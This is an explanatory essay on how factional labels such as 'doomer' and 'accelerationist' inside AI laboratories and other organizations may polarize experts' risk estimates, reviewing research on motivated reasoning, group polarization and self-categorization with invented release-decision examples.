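# How factional labels inside technical organizations polarize risk judgments

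## What a factional label is and how to tell distortion from disagreement

People who build or study a dangerous technology often sort one another into sides. Climate science has "alarmists" and "deniers". Artificial intelligence has "doomers", who think advanced AI could well end in catastrophe, and "accelerationists", who want it built quickly. People also use such labels inside single organizations, where both sides have to make decisions together. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have studied parts of this situation, though mostly in other settings. The practical question is whether the labels change experts' estimates of danger or only reflect existing differences.

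Suppose a laboratory must decide by Friday whether to release a new AI system. Before anyone in the meeting speaks, most of those present could predict that the "safety person" will say the tests were too few and ask for another month, and that the "product person" will say the last three releases went fine and want to ship. If both predictions come true, the two colleagues may have read the evidence carefully and honestly disagreed. Or each may be saying what someone with that label is supposed to say, or have come to believe it for that reason. The meeting looks the same either way, but the chair learns very little about the evidence if the two are reciting expected positions rather than giving their own readings of it.

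### Labels, camps and factions

A label is a name that assigns a person to a side in a dispute. A camp is a group of people who share a position on a risk, or who believe or are believed by others to share one. A faction is a camp within a single organization. For example, accelerationists across the industry are a camp, and those in one company's research division are a faction.

A risk judgment is an estimate of how likely or how bad a harm is, as distinct from a view on what to do about it. Two engineers can both put the chance of a serious incident at 10% and still disagree about the release, because one of them thinks the product will do a lot of good in the meantime. Labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" conflate the two. They also fit real opinions badly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics,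 and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth of the respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, a combination that fits neither label.

A label can name a position, such as "the high estimate", which anyone in the room can adopt or drop, or a kind of person, such as "a doomer". Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, describes how talk about people moves from single observable acts to lasting traits. In a laboratory, "she put this release at 30%" might become "she worries about releases" and then "she is a doomer", losing the occasion and her reasons along the way. Once listeners think in categories, they exaggerate how similar the members of a category are and how much the categories differ. Beukeboom also cites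 evidence that noun labels make a group look more unified. Most of this research concerns categories such as nationality and gender, so applying it to research staff is an extrapolation. It is consistent, though, with *A guide to the AI tribes*, in which Justen tells journalists new to the subject that opinion varies a great deal within each tribe and that a person's affiliation does not reveal their exact beliefs.

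It also matters who chose a label, because it tells readers more about that person's views than about those of an opponent it is applied to. Accelerationists named their own movement, but Field lists "accelerationist" beside "doomer" as an example of name-calling, so the same word can be a self-description or an insult. Carnaghi and Bianchi (2025), writing on derogatory group labels, quote the psychologist Gordon Allport's remark that a speaker who uses one means to reject a person as well as classify them. They also describe an experiment in which simpler labels increased exclusion of a group more than nastier labels did. If that carries over, a bland tag like "safety person" could have some of the effect of an insult, although the experiment tested derogatory terms, not job descriptions. *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* (2015) argues that labels in climate science shut people of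 every opinion out of constructive discussion. Adopting an insult can reverse its effect. In the experiments reported in *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*, people who applied a derogatory group term to themselves afterwards felt more powerful and seemed more powerful to observers.

### Why a gap proves nothing by itself

Distortion is the part of a risk judgment that comes from camp membership rather than from evidence, assumptions or values. Nobody can infer it from the size of the gap between two camps' judgments, because the gap could have many other causes.

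One of them is information. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, shows with an imaginary experiment how a gap can even widen when nobody is biased. The background is Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times better new evidence fits one hypothesis than its rival. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study on whether humans are the main cause of global warming, and all six agree that its ratio is 3. A Democrat who began at 2 to 1 (67%) therefore moves to 6 to 1 (86%). Two of the Republicans had read the study before the experiment began, so their starting odds already include it and they correctly leave them unchanged. The third Republican starts at 1% and rises only to 3%. In Kahan's figures, the Democrats' average rises from about 64% to 81%,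 while the Republicans' stays near 26%. The gap grows from 38 points to about 55, even though no one has weighed the evidence by party. The same thing can happen in a laboratory if the safety team reads a worrying test report in March and the product team first sees it in June.

The third Republican also shows that someone who starts out nearly certain can treat new evidence fairly and still hardly change their mind. Similarly, an engineer who thinks software failures are usually small and fixable will need more persuading that a risk is serious than a colleague who thinks capable systems fail in new ways.

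Distrust of a source can also look like distortion. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) compares a climate sceptic who dismisses a scientific report because its conclusion is unwelcome with one who wants the truth but has little faith in scientists. Both end up with the same belief, so their beliefs alone can't show which is which. But the sceptic who distrusts scientists might accept the same finding from another source, while the one who dislikes the conclusion needs a reason to stop minding it. Similarly, a product manager who discounts the safety team's warnings after several false alarms could either distrust the team or dislike its conclusions.

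Values also affect risk estimates, mostly by shaping which outcomes people count as harm. A team that counts a leak of private conversations as serious harm will report a higher risk than a team that counts only injuries, even if both expect the same events.

These innocent explanations do not show that camps are harmless. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, sets out most of them for the beliefs of political partisans and concedes that the usual evidence cannot exclude them, but still concludes that partisanship biases people. Williams argues that allegiance motivates people to advocate for their side without realizing it, and that this theory explains the whole range of findings better than its rivals do. One of the findings in dispute is that beliefs come in packages. In the United States, for example, a partisan's view of abortion predicts their view of climate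 change, although the two questions have almost no evidence in common. The laboratory counterpart would be a colleague whose estimates of weapons misuse, job losses and software sabotage all rise and fall with a preferred launch date. That pattern is a reason to suspect bias but does not prove it, since people who read the same sources and trust the same colleagues also acquire similar sets of opinions.

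### Selection and influence

Field asked how far respondents agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale of 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Field takes this as a sign that unfamiliarity with the arguments keeps concern low. But people who are already worried are the most likely to look up the arguments and take safety jobs. Fewer than one in ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single safety fellowship, which people presumably apply to because they are concerned.

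Members of a camp may share a view because people who already held it joined (selection) or because the camp changed their minds (influence). Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate how hard it is to separate the two with a parent's question about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. Or they might have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills leads them both to jump. They might also both jump because the bridge they are standing on is collapsing.

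The roller-coaster case causes the most trouble because nobody recorded the taste for thrills. Suppose a cautious temperament leads an engineer to join the safety team and also raises every estimate that engineer makes. If the teammates joined for similar reasons, their estimates will be high too, and last year's will predict the engineer's estimate this year even if the team never discusses risk. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without strong extra assumptions, no analysis of such records can isolate the team's influence. Controlling for the engineer's own earlier estimates does not help, because temperament continues to affect the later ones. So if a company collects estimates on the day of hiring and again two years later, and finds that newcomers drifted toward their teams, it still has not shown that the teams moved them. Shared surroundings, like the collapsing bridge, can also produce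 agreement. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with ties to one another tend to share surroundings, and members of a safety team all read incident reports.

A researcher can measure influence if they can record the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that drives either the friendships or the opinions. An organization can also assign newcomers to review groups at random, which people who study friendships usually cannot do. Temperament then cannot explain why the newcomers' estimates diverge later.

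A team's influence on an engineer's risk estimate, even when proven, is not necessarily distortion. An engineer who raises the estimate from 10% to 25% after new teammates share accident reports has learned something. The change is distortion if the engineer makes it because 10% is an embarrassing estimate to hold on that team.

### Three tests for distortion

Researchers can test whether a label distorts judgment by changing the label while keeping the evidence the same. For example, they can randomly assign reviewers to read the same analysis of a system's failures under either the safety team's name or the product team's. If members of each faction rate the analysis higher under their own side's name, the difference comes from the name rather than from selection. Kahan describes a similar study in which everyone watched the same film of a demonstration, but some were told that the demonstrators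 opposed abortion and others that they were gay-rights advocates. People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed about whether the demonstrators had blocked and screamed at passers-by, and the disagreement reversed when the description changed.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that this is not decisive, because changing a label changes other things too. A reviewer who knows that the product team's last two analyses contained errors has a good reason to rate a third lower. Williams makes the same point about the film, whose viewers may simply have had firm prior beliefs about how each sort of demonstrator behaves. Better designs measure those prior beliefs, use a topic on which people have none, or change what people stand to gain from a conclusion while keeping the source the same. Williams notes that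 recent experiments with such designs do seem to find real bias, at least among political partisans.

Another test compares public and private estimates. The same people answer the same question on the same evidence, once aloud and once anonymously, and any difference shows the effect of having an audience. A safety engineer who says 30% in the meeting and writes 20% on the form may fear looking soft to teammates, or may be bargaining for a two-week delay. Matching answers do not rule out distortion by the label, because someone who has fully adopted a camp's view holds it in private too. In a team of six, people also do not fully trust that the form is anonymous, so they may not answer it candidly.

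The remaining test compares estimates with what later happened. It is the only test that bears on who was right, but it is slow. If one team puts the chance of an incident in a release at 30% and another puts it at 10%, an incident favours the higher estimate by 3 to 1 (0.30 against 0.10), while a release without one favours the lower estimate by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.90 against 0.70). About nine comparable releases in a row without an incident would favour the lower estimate by roughly ten to one.

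The test may give no answer for rare or distant harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were subject experts and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%, and AI reached that level in July 2025. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy also had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run catastrophe, so short-run accuracy is not yet a guide to whose long-run estimates to trust.

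### An invented example

Two imaginary teams in one company estimate the chance of a serious incident in the six months after a release. The safety team's average is 30% and the product team's is 10%, a gap of 20 percentage points.

The company first gives both teams all the documents that either of them holds, and the gap falls from 20 points to 14. Those six points may have come from unequal information, which is not distortion. Alternatively, some members may have relied on their team's known position before the documents arrived because they had little else to go on. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of their party's endorsement, while getting them to think harder did not. The drop fits both explanations, and it does not show that either team read the documents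 fairly.

Next everyone answers again, in private, and the gap falls five points to 9. Of the three changes, this one is the most direct evidence of factional influence, because the evidence and the question stayed the same and only the audience was removed. It doesn't show whether people had adjusted their public answers out of fear of teammates or to bargain over the date. Some of the drop might also have come from asking a second time, after people had slept on it. To check, the company could have had a randomly chosen half of each team answer in public again.

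Then someone asks what "serious incident" means. The safety team had been counting any successful misuse of the system, while the product team had been counting only events that would force a shutdown. They settle on one definition and the gap drops to 4 points. The five points that disappeared came from the teams answering different questions, not from a disagreement about risk. Small differences in wording can change an estimate a lot. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. A person could reasonably say 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star *will* come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one *could* come up.

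How much each step narrows the gap depends partly on the order of the steps. If the teams had agreed on a definition first, that step might have closed eight points and the documents three, so the company cannot report that distortion made up a quarter of the original gap. The last four points could come from different prior assumptions, from a camp's view that its members now hold sincerely, or from one person's answer, since in a team of ten, one person who changes an answer from 10% to 50% moves the average by four points.

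## How discussion and a visible rival move a group's estimate

The two imaginary teams would probably have discussed the release among themselves before giving an estimate. Discussion alone can move a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned, an effect called group polarization. A safety team that begins somewhat worried ends up more worried, and a product team that begins fairly relaxed ends up more relaxed. *Knowledge through social networks* points out that researchers also use "polarization" to mean opinions drifting apart. A team can polarize in the first sense while its members come to agree with one another more.

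### Risky and cautious shifts

In a 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, James Stoner found that groups took more risk than their members did alone. The conventional view had been that committees compromise and so avoid such risks. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes the design. Male graduate students of industrial management read twelve invented problems. In one, a person with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future. The students gave the lowest chance of the company proving financially sound that would make the move worthwhile. They answered alone, then agreed on a unanimous answer as a group, then answered alone again, knowing they could differ from the group.

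Twelve of the thirteen groups tended to give riskier answers than their members had typically given beforehand. In the last private round, the largest share of judgments, 45%, had not moved, while 39% had moved toward risk and 16% toward caution. For some students, then, the change outlasted the meeting, which a wish to reach a unanimous answer and leave cannot explain.

Stoner's question also measured how much risk the students would accept, rather than how large they judged the risk to be. A student who lowers the required chance of success from 7 in 10 to 5 in 10 may not have changed their view of the company's prospects. Similarly, a team in the release example could decide to tolerate a 10% chance of an incident instead of 5% without changing its estimate of that chance. The experiment that founded the field is therefore only indirect evidence about estimates of danger.

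Some later work comes closer. Sunstein reports that groups have polarized on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level Sodom lies, and *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, most of them in West Germany and some on probability estimates. Discussion usually helps, though, when a member knows the answer. A group discussing how many countries are in Africa tends to move toward the member who knows, because that person is usually confident and can give reasons. Nobody on a release committee can know the chance of an incident the way someone can know the number of countries in Africa.

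Experimenters soon found problems that reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. These results were hard to reconcile with explanations in which groups simply embolden people. One such explanation, which an EBSCO encyclopedia entry traces to Wallach, Kogan and Bem in 1964, was that people accept more risk when they believe the whole group shares it. Other researchers then reexamined Stoner's data and found that the largest shifts had come on problems where members already leaned strongly toward risk, while problems where they started near the middle had produced little or no shift. Groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and a stronger initial lean produced a larger shift.

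In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding from risk to attitudes in general. Their French participants rated statements individually, agreed on a group rating, and then rated them individually again. Those who were already critical of the United States became more critical. After this, researchers increasingly called the effect group polarization instead of the risky shift.

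### New arguments and comparison with colleagues

Psychologists have two classic explanations. The first, persuasive arguments theory, starts from the fact that people who lean the same way often do so for different reasons. Suppose three safety engineers all know that testers covered too few cases. One also knows that users broke the safeguards of an earlier model, another that the monitoring system goes offline during updates, and the third that a large customer plans to connect the system to its payments. Each engineer enters the meeting with two reasons for worry and leaves with four. The product team, which knows most of the reasons for thinking the release safe, is not there. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) describes the same process in general terms, with members of a like-minded group exposing one another to more information on the side they already favour.

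This is not obviously distortion, because each engineer has learned two true things and all three should probably worry more. But they should also account for the fact that the group could offer only one kind of reason. An engineer who treats the four reasons as a fair sample of all the relevant considerations will overestimate the risk, even if all four are sound.

The other explanation is social comparison. People want to think well of themselves and want their colleagues to think well of them, so they try to hold a position that compares well with everyone else's. On a safety team, that might mean being slightly more careful than the average colleague. Suppose three members privately put the chance of an incident at 10%, 20% and 30%. The member at 10% thought that estimate was cautious. After hearing that the average is 20%, this member moves to 25%, which raises the team's average to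 25%. Simple conformity would instead draw everyone toward the old average and leave it roughly unchanged.

If comparison with others matters, people should shift when they learn one another's positions without hearing any arguments. Sunstein cites a 1967 experiment by Teger and Pruitt in which people shifted under these conditions about half as much as they did after a discussion. He adds that this does not settle the matter, because a colleague's estimate is also information. An engineer who moves from 10% to 25% after seeing two colleagues' higher estimates may be protecting a reputation, or may reason that two competent people have probably noticed something.

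Researchers argued for years over whether both persuasive arguments and social comparison were needed to explain shifts in group attitudes. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments are enough. Sanders and Baron had held in 1977 that comparison motivates the shifts and arguments mainly help them along. One test put two evenly matched sides in the same group, where comparison should widen the gap between them and an exchange of arguments should narrow it. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which the gap narrowed sharply.

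Daniel Isenberg concluded from a 1986 meta-analysis of the existing studies that both processes contribute. Postmes and Spears, in *Refining the cognitive redefinition of the group*, summarize that literature as giving particular weight to information, and they cite evidence that the balance between the two processes depends on the type of issue. In 2024 *Meta-analysis*, an article on research methods, used the cause of group polarization as its example of a theoretical question that is still unanswered.

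Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that repetition also polarizes groups, which fits neither explanation well. They varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often each heard others speak about it. People who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated and used one another's arguments. This looks more like distortion than learning, because an engineer who explains the same worry in five meetings has no more evidence after the fifth than after the first.

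### Sunstein's account and the Colorado experiment

Sunstein used this research to question the common belief that deliberation improves decisions. If discussion mostly moves a group further in the direction it already leaned, there is no general reason to expect a better result. He was thinking of juries, courts and regulatory commissions as well as political movements. In one jury study, groups that began with high punishment ratings tended to end above their members' median, and groups that began with low ratings tended to end below it.

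He also distinguishes polarization from cascades, in which people go along with a view because others seem to hold it. In his example, A believes that hazardous waste dumps are a serious problem. B doubts it but voices agreement to keep A's good opinion. C also has doubts, but sees two people apparently in agreement and joins them. All three now publicly support a view that only A holds. A cascade can therefore spread an existing position through an organization without the shift toward an extreme that polarization involves.

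Sunstein's remedy is to put people with different reasonable views in the same group. He notes that the diverse groups in James Fishkin's deliberative polls, which receive prepared materials on each issue, do not systematically polarize. But he admits that nobody can say which mix of views is appropriate without already having some opinion on the question. A company that wants a balanced panel on a release has to decide whether to include someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero, and that decision is partly a risk judgment.

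Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie later tested the idea on 63 Colorado citizens in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). The participants came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They discussed global warming (including a climate treaty), affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples, but only with people from their own city. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

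The experiment resembles what happens when a safety team and a product team each hold a meeting before the joint one. The sample was small, however, and effectively smaller than the number of participants, because people in the same discussion influence one another and are not independent cases. Support for a treaty is also a view on what to do, which can harden while a person's estimate of the danger stays the same. Residents of Boulder presumably also know how people in Boulder and Colorado Springs are expected to feel about climate change, so the experiment cannot show whether they moved because of the arguments they heard or because they had a rival in mind.

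### Why the most extreme member can be the most typical

Self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, holds that people who see themselves as members of a group adopt the view thought typical of it. This view, called the prototype, is the position that best distinguishes the group from its rivals, and it may differ from the group's average. The theory therefore explains polarization as a kind of conformity to a prototype that is further from the rival's position than the group's average is.

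The theory locates the prototype with the meta-contrast ratio:

meta-contrast ratio = mean distance from out-group members ÷ mean distance from fellow members

The most typical member is the one with the highest ratio of average distance from rivals to average distance from teammates. Suppose the safety team's members estimate the risk at 10%, 20% and 30%, and three rival product managers estimate it at 1%, 2% and 3%. The member at 30% is 29, 28 and 27 points from the rivals, an average of 28, and 20 and 10 points from the two teammates, an average of 15, which gives a ratio of about 1.87. The same calculation gives 1.80 for the member at 20% and 0.53 for the member at 10%, so the most worried member is the most typical. If the only rivals are instead three outside critics at 37%, 38% and 39%, the member at 10% is the most typical. If both rival groups are present, the member at 20% is.

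| Member's estimate | Rivals at 1, 2 and 3% | Rivals at 37, 38 and 39% | Both rival groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.87 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 30% | 1.87 | 0.53 | 1.20 |

Nobody in this example has learned anything about the system, and the safety team's own estimates are the same in every column. If its members follow the prototype, their answers will still depend on who else is in the room, which would be a fairly pure case of distortion.

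This result depends on how close the rivals are and on the scale used to measure risk. With the rivals at 1% to 3%, the member at 30% scores only slightly higher than the member at 20%. If the product managers were at 7%, 8% and 9%, the lead would be wider, at 1.47 to 1.20, so a nearby rival should push the team harder than a distant one. But many people think about small risks in multiples, so going from 1% to 10% feels like a bigger step than going from 20% to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, which reflects this, the original example gives about 4.4 for the member at 20% and 3.7 for the member at 30%, so the middle member is the most typical even with a single rival. An experimenter who chose the scale after seeing the answers could make the theory fit either result.

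### Experiments with rival groups

The most direct test is by Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*. They predicted that a group would move toward caution when facing a risky rival and toward risk when facing a cautious one, and that a group between the two would not polarize. They told participants the supposed preferences of four people whose attitudes differed from the participants' own. Participants expected their own group to favour more cautious options when the four favoured a risky one, and to favour risk when the four favoured caution. This supports the first step of the theory, that a rival changes what people think their own side's view is, but expecting a group to hold a view is different from holding it oneself.

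Postmes and Spears report that in other experiments, by Mackie and Cooper (1984) and Mackie (1986), arguments were more likely to change people's attitudes when they came from members of their own group, and people also perceived that group's norm as more extreme. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, applied the same theory to conformity and norm formation as well as polarization. Tappin and colleagues' objection to label experiments applies here too, since teammates may persuade an engineer more simply because the engineer has found them more reliable.

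The theory has done worst in small groups talking face to face with no rival mentioned. Postmes and Spears note that researchers who tested it there could not produce reliable polarization. McGarty and colleagues suggested in 1992 that strangers in a temporary group feel little shared identity, so there is hardly a group to conform to. Postmes and Spears reply that most of the experiments that do find polarization used very similar groups of strangers. Their reply seems sound, and it implies that arguments or comparison can produce polarization without a rival.

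Krizan and Baron (2006), in *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas*, used problems like Stoner's and told only some groups what a rival group had chosen. Groups polarized equally whether or not they were told. Participants seldom thought about rivals unprompted, and those who identified more with their own group were no more likely to follow its consensus afterwards. Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2019), in *Conformity to the descriptive norms of people with opposing political or social beliefs*, point out that participants saw the rival's choices only briefly, midway through a 20-minute discussion with their own group, and may have paid them little attention.

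Pryor and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using rivalries people already cared about. Participants imagined seeing a man rob a bank and give all the money to a run-down orphanage, and decided whether to report him. All of them read that about 60% of people on their own side of a social issue, such as gun control, had chosen one option. Half also read that about 85% of people on the other side had chosen the opposite. Learning the other side's choice weakened participants' support for their own side's choice, though it should have strengthened that support if people define themselves against a rival. The shift was not statistically significant among the 264 people in the first experiment, but it was among the 508 in the second, a preregistered study of Democrats and Republicans. The answers in the second experiment were about 286 times more probable under a model in which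 people follow the overall majority than under one based on self-categorization.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people automatically move away from a rival, but it may not apply to a laboratory with established factions. Neither party has a known position on robbers who give to orphanages, and Pryor and colleagues allow that people might still avoid a choice that is strongly stereotypical of the other side, as "ship it now" is of a product team. The rival majority was also much larger than the participants' own, so participants who followed it could reasonably have been trying to follow most people.

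Whether members see one another as individuals also seems to matter. In *Individuality and Social Influence in Groups*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues had Amsterdam students discuss two political topics by computer in groups of three. The computer assigned the students at random, but the researchers told some groups that it had matched them as potential friends and others that it had matched them for a shared outlook. Some groups saw photographs of their members and others saw only codes. On a 9-point scale, where higher scores were further in the direction students already favoured, the groups with a supposed shared outlook averaged 6.93 when they were anonymous and 5.88 when they could see faces. The supposed friends showed the reverse, averaging 5.76 when anonymous and 7.17 when they could see faces.

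Only 30 groups finished, and the difference within the shared-outlook groups fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also measured attitudes only after the discussions, using a pilot survey to infer which way people leaned beforehand. Still, other studies of computer discussions found similar results for groups with a strong common identity. If the result holds at work, a label such as "safety person" would have more influence in a large written channel, where people know most colleagues only by name and team, than in a room where people know one another.

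### Trust in one's own side

Group membership can also lower a risk judgment without any discussion. *When trust goes wrong* (Cruwys, Greenaway and colleagues, 2021) reports eight studies with 4,708 participants. People judged members of their own group to pose less risk than outsiders, and took more risks around fellow members. In studies at festivals, trust accounted for the link between shared membership and risk-taking. In another study, participants trusted untrustworthy-looking faces more, and saw them as less risky, when the faces belonged to their own group. Belief in the other person's integrity was the kind of trust that mattered most consistently.

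Cruwys and colleagues studied risks that arise from other people rather than from software, but engineers often judge a system partly by who built it and who vouches for it. A product manager who trusts the developers may accept their assurance that they have fixed a flaw, and a safety engineer may accept a teammate's untested safeguard for the same reason. This effect would make each team too relaxed about its own work. The meta-contrast ratio predicts a different error, in which the safety team becomes more worried across the board, and a company could have both at once.

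### From short experiments to permanent teams

Much of this evidence comes from students who met for a few minutes to discuss problems that would never affect them. Postmes and colleagues gave their groups 15 minutes per topic. Laboratory staff may discuss one system for months, with real test results to consult and their careers at stake. Even in experiments, groups do not always polarize. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) notes that the effect was largely absent from the one earlier experiment that compared patterns of communication. It also argues that neither classic explanation makes clear what should happen when pressure to reach consensus works against polarization.

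Few recent studies have tried to reproduce group polarization. The newest, *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), simulated discussion groups with language-model agents instead of people. None of the baseline groups polarized. When four agents began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, their consensus moved 0.58 points toward the centre. Telling the agents that they found unfamiliar arguments easier to agree with shifted the result by only 0.19 points. The simulation is weak evidence about people, since language models may be more inclined to compromise, but it shows that exchanging opinions is not enough to polarize every kind of group.

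The explanations also predict different patterns in a permanent team. If new arguments cause the shifts, they should get smaller as colleagues run out of things to tell one another, and a safety team's tenth meeting about the same system should move its estimate much less than the first. If comparison with a rival causes them, the estimate could move at any time, for example when a new and more impatient head of product arrives. A company could get some evidence about which process was at work by recording its teams' estimates before and after such an appointment, provided the test results stayed the same.

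## Whether experts read evidence according to their camp

An engineer reading a test report alone, with no teammates to impress or rivals to oppose, might still accept or dismiss it according to which camp it helps. Psychologists have mostly looked for this behaviour through experiments on members of the public. Most research on experts consists of surveys, which record what people in different jobs believe but not how they came to believe it.

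### Evidence as a test of loyalty

Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a valued group. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) explains it through incentives. Ordinary citizens who are wrong about climate change suffer almost no harm from the mistake, because no single person's vote or shopping affects the climate. But if their friends and colleagues treat the answer as a sign of loyalty, they can lose trust, friendships and even work by disagreeing. Believing what the group believes then makes sense for each person, although everyone is worse off if the whole country does it.

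Only part of this argument applies to a laboratory. Colleagues can punish an engineer for an unwelcome estimate, probably more severely than neighbours can, since they may also influence pay and promotion. But an engineer's estimate may help decide whether a system ships, and an incident a month later could show that it was wrong. Members of the public rarely face that kind of correction.

Kahan and colleagues also stress that the conditions for this kind of reasoning are rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work on bacterial infections or whether mobile phone radiation is a health risk, because nobody treats those beliefs as signs of party membership. If the theory is right, a laboratory's factions should read evidence differently only on the few questions where an answer has become a sign of membership, such as the chance of catastrophe, and reason normally about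 the rest.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman had earlier applied the idea to scientific consensus. They described invented scientists with impressive credentials and asked participants whether each one was an expert on a subject such as climate change. Each scientist's book described the risk as high in one version and low in another. Participants were more willing to accept the scientist as an expert when the book took the view common among people who shared their cultural values. Someone who judges expertise this way can sincerely conclude that most experts are on their side.

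The 2017 study tested whether skill with numbers protects people from reading evidence according to their camp. A sample of 1,111 American adults took a short maths test and then read the results of an invented experiment on a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have made rashes worse, since only 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two usual shortcuts, comparing 223 with 75 or with 107, would wrongly suggest that the cream works.

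Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime instead of rashes. It showed how many cities had seen crime fall or rise, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer. As expected, people who were good at maths did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban, answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among people who were good at maths. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, looking for a mistake in their first impression only when it was unwelcome.

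It would be a problem for an organization if its experts read evidence according to their camp. A good statistician on the product team would be better than other people at finding flaws in the safety team's report, but might never look as hard for flaws in the product team's own report.

### A party's name on a claim

The gun experiment varied the subject and the result, but not who was speaking. Geoffrey Cohen's 2003 experiments came closer to testing the effect of a label. Liberal and conservative students read about a welfare policy that was either generous or strict. When Cohen named no party, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives preferred the strict one. When he told them which party supported the policy, they followed their own party whatever the policy contained, so liberal students supported a strict policy if they thought Democrats did.

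The students also denied that their party had influenced them, though they expected other people, especially opponents, to be influenced by party. An organization therefore can't learn much by asking its staff whether a report's author affected their reading of it. However, Cohen mainly asked about support for a policy, not the size of a danger. Students who trusted their party could also have taken its support as a sign that the policy had merits the article left out.

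A rival's support for a claim may put people off it. Merkley and Stecula compared decades of American news coverage of climate change with changes in public opinion. They argue that Republican voters became more sceptical partly in reaction to the Democratic politicians who dominated the coverage. Their comparison can't rule out other influences over the same years, such as campaigning by conservative organizations. The finding fits poorly with the experiments by Pryor and colleagues, but those used an invented dilemma, whereas Republicans had seen Democrats campaign on climate change for years.

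### Weak replications and a joint test by opponents

The gun experiment's most worrying result, that numeracy worsens political bias, has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not clearly reproduce it. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Numeracy therefore probably does not worsen the bias, but neither study shows that it protects people from it.

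Differences in prior belief could also produce the original pattern, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue about studies of this type generally. A reader who has seen ten studies finding that handgun bans reduce crime has good reason to suspect an error and check the arithmetic when a table appears to show the opposite. Checking only the surprising results is still a flaw, because what the table shows does not depend on the reader's opinions, but people with no loyalty to any group would do it too. Programmers do the same when they look for bugs only after a program gives an unexpected answer.

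The theory's application to consensus is also disputed. If people judge experts by their camp, telling the public that scientists agree about climate change should push the camps further apart. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), the psychologist Sander van der Linden and coauthors reply to Kahan's criticism of their work and say that this prediction has largely failed. Both they and Kahan are parties to the dispute, so it is harder to take either side's summary of the literature at face value.

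Researchers on opposite sides of a related dispute have since tried to settle it together in an adversarial collaboration. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid in their beliefs than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or people at the extremes are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity but unanimously accepted only one, how far people change a belief after reading evidence. Participants rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read that research supported it, and rated it again. The statements came in matched pairs, so that some people read that the American economy performs better under Democratic presidents, for example, and others read that state economies perform better under Republican governors.

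Two studies with 6,181 Americans gave similar results. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% of participants moved toward the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away from it. In the first study, liberals moved by an average of 20 points and conservatives by 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. People with more extreme politics moved less, but only by about 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity.

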